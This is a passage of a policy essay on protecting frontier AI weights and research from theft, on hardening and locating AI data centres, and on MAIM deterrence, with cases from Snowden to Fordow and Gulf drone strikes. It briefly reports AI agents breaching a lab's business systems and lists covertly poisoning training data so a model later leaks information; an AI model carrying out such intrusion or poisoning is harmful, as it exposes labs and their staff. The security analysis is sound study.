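Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory in 1972 that did research for Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 the laboratory sent him to the restricted plant at Almelo for 16 days to help translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. A colleague there saw him taking notes in a foreign script. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and used them to start the country's enrichment programme. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence in 1983, but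 an appeal court overturned the conviction because he hadn't been properly served with the summons.

Almelo's fence kept out people whom the managers didn't let in, but they let Khan in because the translation was urgent and he knew the languages. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, later said that the authorities had suspected Khan while he was still in the country, and that the CIA had asked them to leave him alone so that it could watch him. If so, a government gave up secrets to learn about a rival's programme, much as advocates of exposed AI labs want governments to do, and it lost far more than it expected.

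Edward Snowden's leak is the strongest evidence against relying on a fortified building to protect secrets. In 2012 he worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping agency, in a former aircraft factory under a pineapple field in Hawaii. The site had guards, secure rooms and several metres of earth overhead. By his own account, Snowden copied secret documents onto memory cards smaller than a fingernail and carried them out past the guards, sometimes hidden in a Rubik's Cube. In 2013 he flew to Hong Kong and gave the documents to journalists.

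The NSA responded by changing how it supervises its own people. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". Two authorised people must now approve any task involving sensitive data or high risk. The agency also watches staff for abnormal behaviour and runs independent audits. Two-person approval would probably have stopped Snowden, who had wide access as a system administrator and mostly worked alone.

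Fortified sites haven't stopped every insider. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking files home for up to 20 years, and seized about 50 terabytes of data. Not all of it was secret, but 50 terabytes could hold 25 copies of a model with a trillion weights. A year later Reality Winner, also a contractor, printed one secret report and mailed it to a news website. Records showed that only six people had printed it, so investigators found her quickly, but they couldn't get the report back.

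### The record at AI companies

The public record of theft at AI companies is short, and it includes no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Three cases show how people have tried to get other information out.

#### Google and Linwei Ding

Ding, the Google engineer, pasted confidential material into a notes application and uploaded it as PDFs. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, and later added more charges. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He had taken hundreds of documents about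 AI chip technology to build a startup in China. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but it doesn't require the involvement of a foreign intelligence service.

In September 2026 a judge sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). These penalties are unlikely to deter anyone to whom a state offers a large salary or a company of their own.

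A stronger building wouldn't have helped Google. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to make him appear to be at work when he was in China, so the door system helped hide his absence. An isolated network would have done more, because his method needed a computer that could reach both Google's secrets and his private account, and SL5 doesn't allow one.

#### Anthropic and Cathedral

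In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's business systems. Its AI agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached meeting records, salaries and internal messages, including discussions of advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

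Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). The agents didn't reach source code or weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to the bare minimum.

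Walls could not have stopped this intrusion, because nobody went near a building. The intrusion is also weak evidence that Anthropic's weights are safe, since the intruder was a small startup looking for a reward, not an intelligence service with years to work on it. It does show that a company can keep its weights separate from its office software, and that the office software may still contain a lot that a rival would like to read.

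#### OpenAI and the hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days and its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October. He had no permission to enter the room, but office cameras had recorded him near it about six times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint alleges that a camera OpenAI added to the room after finding the recorder filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. His defence has asked the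 public to withhold judgment, and the complaint doesn't say why he might have wanted the recordings.

Of the three cases, only this one would clearly have been helped by a better building. A room that met SL5's rules would have kept out an employee without permission to enter, and nobody could have brought in a recorder. Shielding might have done nothing, because a recorder that stores sound for later collection doesn't need to transmit.

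Two days is a good result compared with an earlier case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans let it through a guarded door. The device had no battery and worked only when someone outside beamed radio waves at it. The Americans didn't find it until 1952.

### Why ideas are harder to confine

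Nearly everything the atomic spies passed on was knowledge. Physical material was much easier to keep on site. The Joint Committee describes one scientist who gave the Soviets small laboratory samples of uranium, and another who left Los Alamos with a little plutonium as a souvenir. There is no record of anyone taking out enough material for a bomb.

Weights are like the plutonium in that a lab can keep them in a few places and control what leaves. But output limits and searches at the door do almost nothing to stop a researcher from walking out with an understanding of why a training method works.

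Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of such knowledge at RAND, in the report they published in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts in AI and security and listed 44 ways of stealing research ideas. Most also apply to weights, but six are new:

- drawing information out of staff in friendly conversation
- getting it from former employees
- reading screens over people's shoulders
- watching or listening from outside the building
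- planting cameras or microphones inside
- secretly corrupting training data so that a model later leaks information

The experts consistently treated human intelligence, meaning attacks through people, as the highest-priority threat. They thought some methods were feasible even for amateurs, including tricking staff and using passwords left exposed. These are the opinions of a small group, not test results, but they fit the historical cases well.

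The 44 methods fall into nine categories. Nine methods involve physical access to equipment, and another nine involve eavesdropping or unusual ways into a network. A fortified building helps most against these 18, though some of them happen elsewhere, such as the theft of a laptop from a researcher's home. It does little against any of the other 26, which include bribery, flawed software and compromised suppliers.

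The study sets out five levels of protection for ideas, one for each of the five classes of attacker in RAND's scale for weights. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Examples of what the lab adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep experimental models off the public internet |
| 2 | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it; follow set procedures when staff leave |
| 3 | Divide research into formal compartments with access lists and code names; ban personal devices; monitor staff for unusual behaviour |
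| 4 | Encrypt each compartment with its own keys; require two people for the most sensitive material; search staff on the way out; plant false details to trace leaks |
| 5 | Bar staff in the top compartments from working in any other; require national clearance; ban remote work; possibly house staff on site |

The fifth level looks a lot like Los Alamos, with a closed site, restricted travel and staff living next to their work. But it would have no weekly meeting where scientists from every group discussed the whole design, and only people cleared by a single country could see the most sensitive ideas. That second rule would have kept them from Fuchs, who came with the British.

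It wouldn't automatically have kept out Hall, Greenglass, Seborer or Koval, who were all Americans. A thorough investigation might have caught some of them. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League before the war, and Koval had spent years in Moscow, but Hall was too young to have much of a record to investigate.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalizing research is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Oppenheimer made the same argument to Groves. A lab that accepts this argument and loosens compartmentalization will do research faster, but it will lose more if one of its scientists turns out to be a spy.

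Stolen ideas can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights. A thief with the weights and enough chips can use the model at once. Applying a stolen training method takes chips, data and engineers, but the method can be used on one generation of models after another. A state with a large AI programme might therefore prefer a good spy in the research team to a copy of the current model.

### What walls still achieve

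The cases above are a biased sample. They are famous because someone got secrets out and the public later learned of it. There is no trial or memoir about an agent who saw a site's defenses and gave up, and a security service that catches a spy may keep quiet to protect its methods.

A clean record can also mean that spies went undetected. In 1951 the Joint Committee wrote that no known spy had breached America's atomic defences since mid-1946. An official could have said the same about Los Alamos in 1945, when at least four spies were working there. Fewer spies may still have got in after 1946, for two reasons unrelated to stronger buildings. The law that created the Atomic Energy Commission that year required FBI investigations of people with access to its secrets. Soviet intelligence had also shut down much of its American network after two defections in late 1945, so the better record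 doesn't prove that the new checks worked.

Los Alamos did slow spying. When Fuchs moved there in August 1944, Gold lost contact with him and didn't see him again until February 1945, when Fuchs was visiting his sister in Massachusetts. They met only three times during Fuchs's nearly two years at the laboratory. Those meetings were enough to pass on a bomb design, but they would be too few for a spy who had to smuggle a model out through a strict output limit or keep up with research that changes every week.

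A fortified site also forces a rival to find an insider, which is risky. In early 1943 a friend approached Oppenheimer about passing information to the Soviets. He refused and reported it to Army security months later, though his account was misleading. Fuchs and Hall, the two most valuable spies at Los Alamos, had both volunteered. A hacker who can reach a lab from abroad doesn't need a volunteer, can try as often as he likes and usually can't be arrested. A lab that blocks remote access and eavesdropping removes its rival's easiest methods and leaves the ones most likely to go wrong.

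Ordinary offices need better protection than they have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers entered offices at 46 companies and tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. A locked door and a guard who checks badges would stop most such attempts.

Experts disagree about how much further to go. In the RAND study, some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded facilities and similar measures were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. The intelligence veterans probably know more about what states can do, but they may also favor such measures because they have spent their careers working with them. Their case is fairly strong for protecting model weights, since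 signals that leak through a thin wall may reveal the encryption keys. It is weaker for protecting ideas, because people who discuss them in a shielded room can still reveal them after they leave.

A thicker roof or a deeper basement would not have stopped the theft in any of the cases above, and Snowden's workplace already had both. Background checks, two-person approval, tighter compartmentalization and searches might have stopped the insiders, and these measures work equally well in a building that a missile could destroy.

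Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that labs can keep a superpower's spies out, and the historical record supports them on the theft of ideas. Good security is therefore less of a threat to the standoff they want to preserve, because a rival would still learn something about the lab's work. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed no surprise, since his spies had been reporting on it for years. But he responded by ordering his own scientists to work faster rather than by trying to stop the American project.

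## Whether theft prevention gives cover for hardening

A thicker roof would not have stopped insiders like Fuchs, Khan or Snowden, so a government that builds one over an AI site is probably worried about something other than spies, though it may not want to admit that. The danger for MAIM is that a state hardens a site against a rival's attack while telling the rival that the hardening is meant to protect against thieves, terrorists or accidents. By the time the rival realizes this is false, it may be too late to stop the project.

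The owner's stated reason for hardening may be sincere. An owner may fear both militants with drones and a superpower with missiles, and build one roof to protect against both. A metre of concrete raises the project's chance of surviving by the same amount whatever the owner's motive. But the motive affects how a rival responds, because a government will act differently if it thinks another country is afraid than if it thinks that country is about to dominate it.

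### Telling defence from offence

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, even if none of them wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Fixed forts can't be used to invade anyone, so a state that builds forts instead of tanks protects itself and shows its neighbours that it is peaceful. If the same equipment serves for both attack and defence, the neighbours learn little from it and may prepare for the worst.

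Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Jervis counted a missile shield over cities as offensive because it would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, and the superpowers limited such shields in 1972 for the same reason. MAIM extends this reversal to AI sites. A bunker over a data centre can't hurt anyone, but it would let the owner finish a project that rivals expected to be able to stop.

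A rival assessing an AI site therefore has to distinguish security against theft from hardening against attack. If it finds hardening, it also has to work out whether the owner fears militants, a hostile neighbour or the rival itself. Several governments had to make a similar judgement about a uranium plant in Iran.

### A plant inside a mountain

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a new uranium enrichment plant. The same centrifuges can make lightly enriched uranium for power stations and highly enriched uranium for bombs. The plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building it in secret for years. According to the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the plant was on a Revolutionary Guards base.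 American officials suspected that Iran had written to the IAEA only because it feared exposure.

In letters quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said it had prepared "contingency centers" for various organisations because threats of attack had grown. It said its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was among the threatened targets, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for one of these centres to continue enrichment after an attack.

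Iran said openly that it was using the mountain to protect its centrifuges from air strikes, and did not present this as protection against thieves or accidents. The other governments doubted that the centrifuges were for peaceful use.

Iran had some reason to fear an attack. An article on Common Dreams (2009) notes that US media had reported a second American carrier group heading for the Persian Gulf in December 2006. In March 2007 Iran stopped applying a rule it had accepted in 2003, which required it to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. But New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* mocks the idea that fear of attack had forced a peaceful programme into hiding.

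Iran's dates also looked doubtful. Iran said it had assigned the site to enrichment in the second half of 2007, but satellite pictures showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the rule on early notice. The IAEA held that the rule applied to Iran whichever date was correct.

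The size of the plant alarmed other states most. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, while Iran had designed Natanz to hold 54,000 to fuel one power station, according to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*. American officials thought 3,000 could make roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year. President Obama called the plant's size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program" (The White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009), and an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2009) found the evidence of a military purpose compelling. In their own briefing, the officials were more cautious, accepting that Iran might use the plant for research and standing by the judgement that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003.

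Even if Iran was telling the truth about its fear of attack, that fear was almost no evidence of what it intended. A state with a peaceful plant and dangerous enemies would want to build it under a mountain, but so would a state planning a bomb. Analysts therefore had to rely on the plant's size and secrecy. The secrecy also made the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants. In November 2009 the IAEA's board urged Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and history, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

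Analysts could help establish an enrichment plant's purpose by comparing its 3,000 centrifuges with the number a power station needs. The purpose of a buried data centre would be harder to judge, because no particular number of chips indicates a single use.

### What the rock did against bombs

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran had by then been enriching uranium at Fordow to 60%, close to weapons grade. The attackers also bombed Natanz and Isfahan, so they did not target Fordow simply because it was buried. But its depth limited who could attack it. Israel had no conventional bomb likely to reach the centrifuge halls, while the United States had the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 13.6-tonne bomb that only its B-2 bombers carry in service.

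American aircraft dropped 12 of these bombs on Fordow in pairs, leaving six craters, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. They seem to have aimed at ventilation shafts that were visible in satellite pictures taken during construction. People and machines inside a mountain need air, and the shafts that supply it are a weak point that is hard to hide while they are being dug.

The IAEA judged from satellite pictures that Fordow had suffered "very significant damage", Iran International reports. Five months later, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reviewed the bombed sites in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. They saw little activity at Fordow, where the ruined shafts had been filled in, and concluded that Iran probably couldn't enrich uranium in any significant quantity, according to The Yeshiva World's *Five Months After the 12-Day War*.

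The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. They did little new damage to the enrichment plants and concentrated on places where Iran might turn uranium into a weapon, according to an analysis of satellite images reported by The Jerusalem Post. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* still described the Fordow enrichment plant as severely damaged but not necessarily destroyed.

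Nobody outside Iran can check what it is doing at the sites bombed in 2025, because it has refused to let inspectors back into any of them, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Four Western governments demanded access again on 19 November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Meanwhile, Iran kept building at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, where it had announced a deeply buried centrifuge factory in 2020. President Trump repeatedly threatened to bomb that site, but Ynet reported that he had so far held back.

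The mountain over Iran's Fordow plant protected it from Israeli bombs, but probably helped to bring the United States into the war, since the plant would have survived if the Americans had stayed out. It also gave Israel a deadline. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop its programme. Israel didn't attack then, but a government that believes it will soon be unable to stop a rival's programme has a reason to strike before it is ready, and perhaps before it is sure.

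The strike on Iran's plant gives some support to MAIM, because building the plant under a mountain didn't save it. But the strike also ended the inspections that might have shown what was left, and Iran kept digging elsewhere.

### Real attacks on data centres

Iran expected an attack that came 16 years later. Owners of data centres in the Gulf don't have to predict one. Beyond the strikes on Amazon's sites in early March 2026, which interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, the news reports describe three more incidents in Bahrain:

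- Later in March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's services again, and the company asked customers to keep moving their work to other regions, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.
- Around the start of April, another strike damaged Amazon's operations and a fire broke out. It came a day after the Revolutionary Guards had threatened American technology companies, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026).
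- On 21 July, Iran hit an Amazon data centre with missiles, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

Reports differ on the number of attacks. CNN calls the July attack the second on that data centre and dates the first to 30 April, although Amazon had already reported damage in Bahrain in early March. CNN counts at least five data centres attacked across the region, including one in Iran that the United States attacked. Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

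Iran said it hit the Bahrain site in July because Amazon supplies cloud services to American military intelligence. It wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Kahn reports that an Iranian news agency had given a similar reason in March. The US armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, so the claim was at least plausible. A company could therefore stay out of any race for AI dominance and still lose a building because of one of its customers.

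In April Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi that is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI and other American firms. The military released a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops. The owners had not made the site's location public.

### What governments and companies proposed

The Emirati government responded by rethinking the whole project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which cites six mostly anonymous sources. The original plan was a single 26-square-kilometre campus drawing five gigawatts. The first gigawatt will probably go ahead there with some protection against air attack, and the rest will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering putting some data centres underground, and those with the most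 sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling.

G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review to meet standards of "security, resilience and operational" performance. That statement is broad enough to cover either theft prevention or hardening against strikes. *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers*, a policy paper from TRENDS Research & Advisory, similarly puts model theft and the disruption of infrastructure under one "shield". Its measures are mostly about computer security, but a government that adopted this vocabulary could pay for both from a budget labelled "AI security".

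Others want air defence. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) describes a choice between batteries dedicated to data centres and a national system that protects them along with everything else. He adds that owners could harden and hide buildings, pile earth against them and clear nearby ground that might mask incoming weapons. He is encouraged that only 150 of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of its 5,208 drones had got through by 6 May.

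Those rates are less reassuring for a single building. If each drone had the same chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attack with 14 drones would have an even chance of getting at least one through to the site, and an attack with 60 would have a 95% chance. With missiles, about ten would give an even chance. Air-defence batteries around the site might do better than the national average, and a weapon that gets through can still miss. But defences of this quality would leave a data centre vulnerable to any state with a large stock of missiles, and China's missiles are probably harder to stop than Iran's.

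Insurers are less hopeful about hardening. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and CNN reports that not much can be done to protect them against bombs and drones. Operators mostly rely on other sites to take over the work if one is hit. Fortune (2026) also expected Gulf governments to spread their data centres over more places. For MAIM, dispersal has some of the same effect as hardening, because a rival would need more weapons to stop a project that can move between sites. Dispersal works less well for a single large training run than for serving customers, because the training run needs its chips closely connected.

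### Time and money underground

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that burial is too slow and expensive to be practical, few states will look for a pretext to do it. But they don't show how they reached their estimates that burial would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports much lower figures from Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas company that sells bunker space. He said a new underground, nuclear-hardened data centre in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. It would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three on the surface. A shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers.

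Both sides have a stake in whether bunkers are practical. Hall sells them, and the case for MAIM is stronger if they are impractical. The two sides are also considering facilities of different sizes. Most of Hall's customers want something smaller than a city block, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of the largest supercomputer in the world, which they expect to be far harder to cool than smaller underground sites. Neither estimate is an engineering study of an underground gigawatt data center.

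Rough arithmetic suggests that cost is the weaker barrier to burying an AI campus. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus has four million square feet of floor. If Hall's extra $1,000 per square foot applied at that scale, burial would add $4 billion, or about 13%, to a $30 billion project like the first phase of Stargate UAE. Gulf developers already expect to pay 15 to 20% more for hardening, anti-drone systems and backup power on the surface, according to Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*. Deep tunnels and underground cooling could cost several times Hall's figure, but a rich government might still pay.

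The "several hundred billion" that Hendrycks and colleagues quote is also a total, of which digging is only a part. Soliman puts a gigawatt of computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, so a five-gigawatt site would cost $150 billion to $250 billion even above ground. Much of the quoted total may be for chips that the owner would buy anyway.

Construction time is a stronger obstacle to hardening. If a hardened site takes three to five times the normal schedule, it would take 4.5 to 15 years to build. Fordow supports the slower estimate. Iran resumed building in 2006 and planned to open the plant in 2011, even though it was small and some construction had already been done at the site. A lab that expects automated researchers by 2028 can't wait that long. It would also have to guess years ahead how many chips it will want.

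Cheaper forms of hardening avoid most of this delay, so they are the measures most worth disguising. An owner can thicken a roof, put walls around the chillers or buy interceptors without delaying the opening much.

### Signs a rival could see

The table compares what a foreign analyst might see at a site secured only against theft and at a hardened site. The entries are judgements based on how such sites work, and an owner could try to fake or hide any of these signs.

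| Sign | Secured only against theft | Hardened against strikes | Visible from a satellite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation | Foundations and cable trenches | Deep pits or tunnels, heaps of broken rock | Clearly, during construction |
| Cover | Normal roof, with shielding inside | Metres of concrete, soil or rock | Burial clearly; a thick slab only while workers pour it |
| Openings | Few doors, all guarded | Tunnel mouths, air shafts, blast doors | Mostly during construction |
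| Cooling | Rows of chillers in the open | Chillers behind walls, duplicated or far apart | Clearly |
| Air defence | None, or jammers and nets | Radars and missile launchers | Usually, but crews can move them |
| Building time | About one and a half to three years | Longer for burial; little change for a thick roof | From repeated pictures |

Large excavations are very hard to hide. Digging one hall of 100,000 square feet, ten metres high, would remove about 93,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock takes up roughly 50% more space once broken, so a truck carrying ten cubic metres would need about 14,000 trips to haul it away.

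Cooling would reveal what the tunnels are for. A gigawatt of chips produces a gigawatt of heat. Carrying it out in water that warms by 10°C would take about 24 tonnes of water every second, and the heat would still have to leave through equipment on the surface. Even Fordow, which needed a tiny fraction of that power, had a separate building for transformers and water chillers.

Fordow also shows how long the last step can take. Satellites recorded digging there as early as 2002, and American agencies watched the site for several years before they had high confidence, in early 2009, that it was an enrichment plant. Analysts could probably identify a buried AI site sooner because it would need such large power lines, but they would still not know what its models were doing or whom its owner feared.

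A thick slab inside an ordinary-looking building is the hardest case to detect. Satellites might photograph the steel and wet concrete for a few weeks, but after that the building would look like any other. Its owner could say the roof was heavy because of radio shielding or rooftop machinery.

### How far the excuse would carry

Theft prevention gives poor cover for hardening against bombs, because SL5 as drafted doesn't require burial or a blast-resistant roof. If an owner cites it to explain a bunker, anyone who reads the document can see that the explanation is false. A lab that also follows the draft's rules against sabotage has a slightly better explanation, because it can say that it has promised to keep its machines running, but a bunker still goes well beyond what those rules require.

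Terrorism is a better excuse for hardening than theft prevention. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones that data centres were already defending against car bombs and smuggled explosives before the war. They had blast-proof windows, reinforced doors and vehicle barriers, but missile protection had not been the top priority. An owner can add more of these defences without arousing much suspicion. The excuse fails for protection stronger than any terrorist attack would require, such as a bunker-strength roof.

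The excuse also has to change what the rival does. Iran's explanation didn't convince Washington, Paris or London, but they responded with negotiations and threats of sanctions, and the bombing didn't come until 2025. So an owner may not need to be believed. If doubt keeps rivals arguing with each other for two years, that could be long enough to finish a short AI project, though not a bunker that takes five years to build. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rumours of fortification can frighten a government, an implausible cover story may bring an attack sooner than an honest statement would.

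A state has the best cover for hardening when it faces a visible enemy. The Emirates can point to burned buildings in their own country, and Russia can point to the Ukrainian drones that hit Yandex, but a lab in Wyoming has no such enemy nearby. Even where the threat is real, a rival can compare the protection with the weapons it is supposed to stop. The threat of Iranian drones justifies nets, jammers and a stronger roof, but not a hall so deep that only an American bunker-buster could reach it. Iran also has ballistic missiles, which makes the comparison less clear.

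That leaves a gap that an American company could use without building anything suspicious at home. The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips. If they move part of the campus into the mountains of Fujairah, they will have an honest reason, and the machines inside may be running an American lab's best models. China would then face a hardened American project, and its owner would never have needed a pretext for hardening it.

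## Publishing where AI sites are and how they are laid out

A campus inside the Fujairah mountains would be hard to destroy but easy to find, because satellites would photograph the digging. MAIM depends on sites being easy to find, since a state can't credibly threaten one it hasn't found. But security staff prefer to reveal as little as possible. At SL4, RAND wants labs to keep details of the system protecting their weights confidential, and a cautious security chief might want to keep the building's address confidential too.

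Hiding an AI site's address would do little to stop theft, because someone planning to copy a model needs mostly different facts from someone planning an air strike. The ratings below are judgements, and the last column describes the largest sites.

| Information | Use to a state planning a strike | Use to a thief | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Essential | Small, except to spies and raiders on the spot | Mostly |
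| Size and power | Shows which sites matter most | Shows which sites are worth the effort | Roughly |
| Outer structure | Shows where to aim and how big a weapon to use | Helps raiders, not hackers | Mostly |
| Which building holds which work | Separates an alarming project from ordinary services | Shows where to look for the weights | Seldom |
| Floor plans and guard routines | Small | Large for raiders and bribed staff | Hardly at all |
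| Network design | None for a missile, large for a cyberattack | Large | Hardly at all |

To aim a missile at an AI site, a rival needs the site's coordinates, which a hacker on another continent can do without. A plan of the site's network is no help in aiming a missile, but it is very valuable to a hacker who wants to copy or delete the weights. A rival would want the plan for covert sabotage, but no lab could share it without making theft easier too.

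Labs can still be open about the general rules they follow. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft SL5 standard. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how a system works, so that only the key has to stay secret. A lab mainly needs to hide how it applied the rules: which products it bought, where it made exceptions, and which weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet.

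It is hardest to decide whether to publish which building holds which work, because a rival and a thief both want to know it. Unlike the purpose of a missile silo, this information also goes out of date quickly, since a company can switch a hall full of chips from answering customers to automated research overnight.

### What satellites and permits already show

The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres. It covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it listed 99 sites in several countries, whose computers could together draw 15.7 gigawatts. The three largest were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 megawatts), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 megawatts).

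Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers locate AI sites. They learn of a site from news, company announcements or social media, sometimes with only a county name. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite pictures for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

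The cooling units also reveal roughly how much computing goes on inside. The researchers count them, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The figure in a permit was almost identical. They convert power to a number of chips using what they know about which company owns which chips.

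Permits supply many of the remaining details. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air. The application may list every generator and the planned number of buildings, and sometimes includes blueprints. Anyone can download many of these documents from a local government's website.

The estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. When its researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside.

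Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database of AI sites covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch started with the United States, put the biggest sites first and mostly left out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence service with its own satellites and agents can presumably find a good deal more.

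Chinese sites are visible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023 to an estimated 170 megawatts in August 2026. The analysts took cars parked outside, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears on the fans as signs that buildings were running. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, while the blades are moving. For another building, the analysts learned from a local government notice when it was finished.

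The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that good commercial images show perimeter fences, entrances, roads and vehicles, and cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the foundations, from which an analyst might estimate how many rows of computers the hall will hold. The owner can't make this small part of the floor plan secret again.

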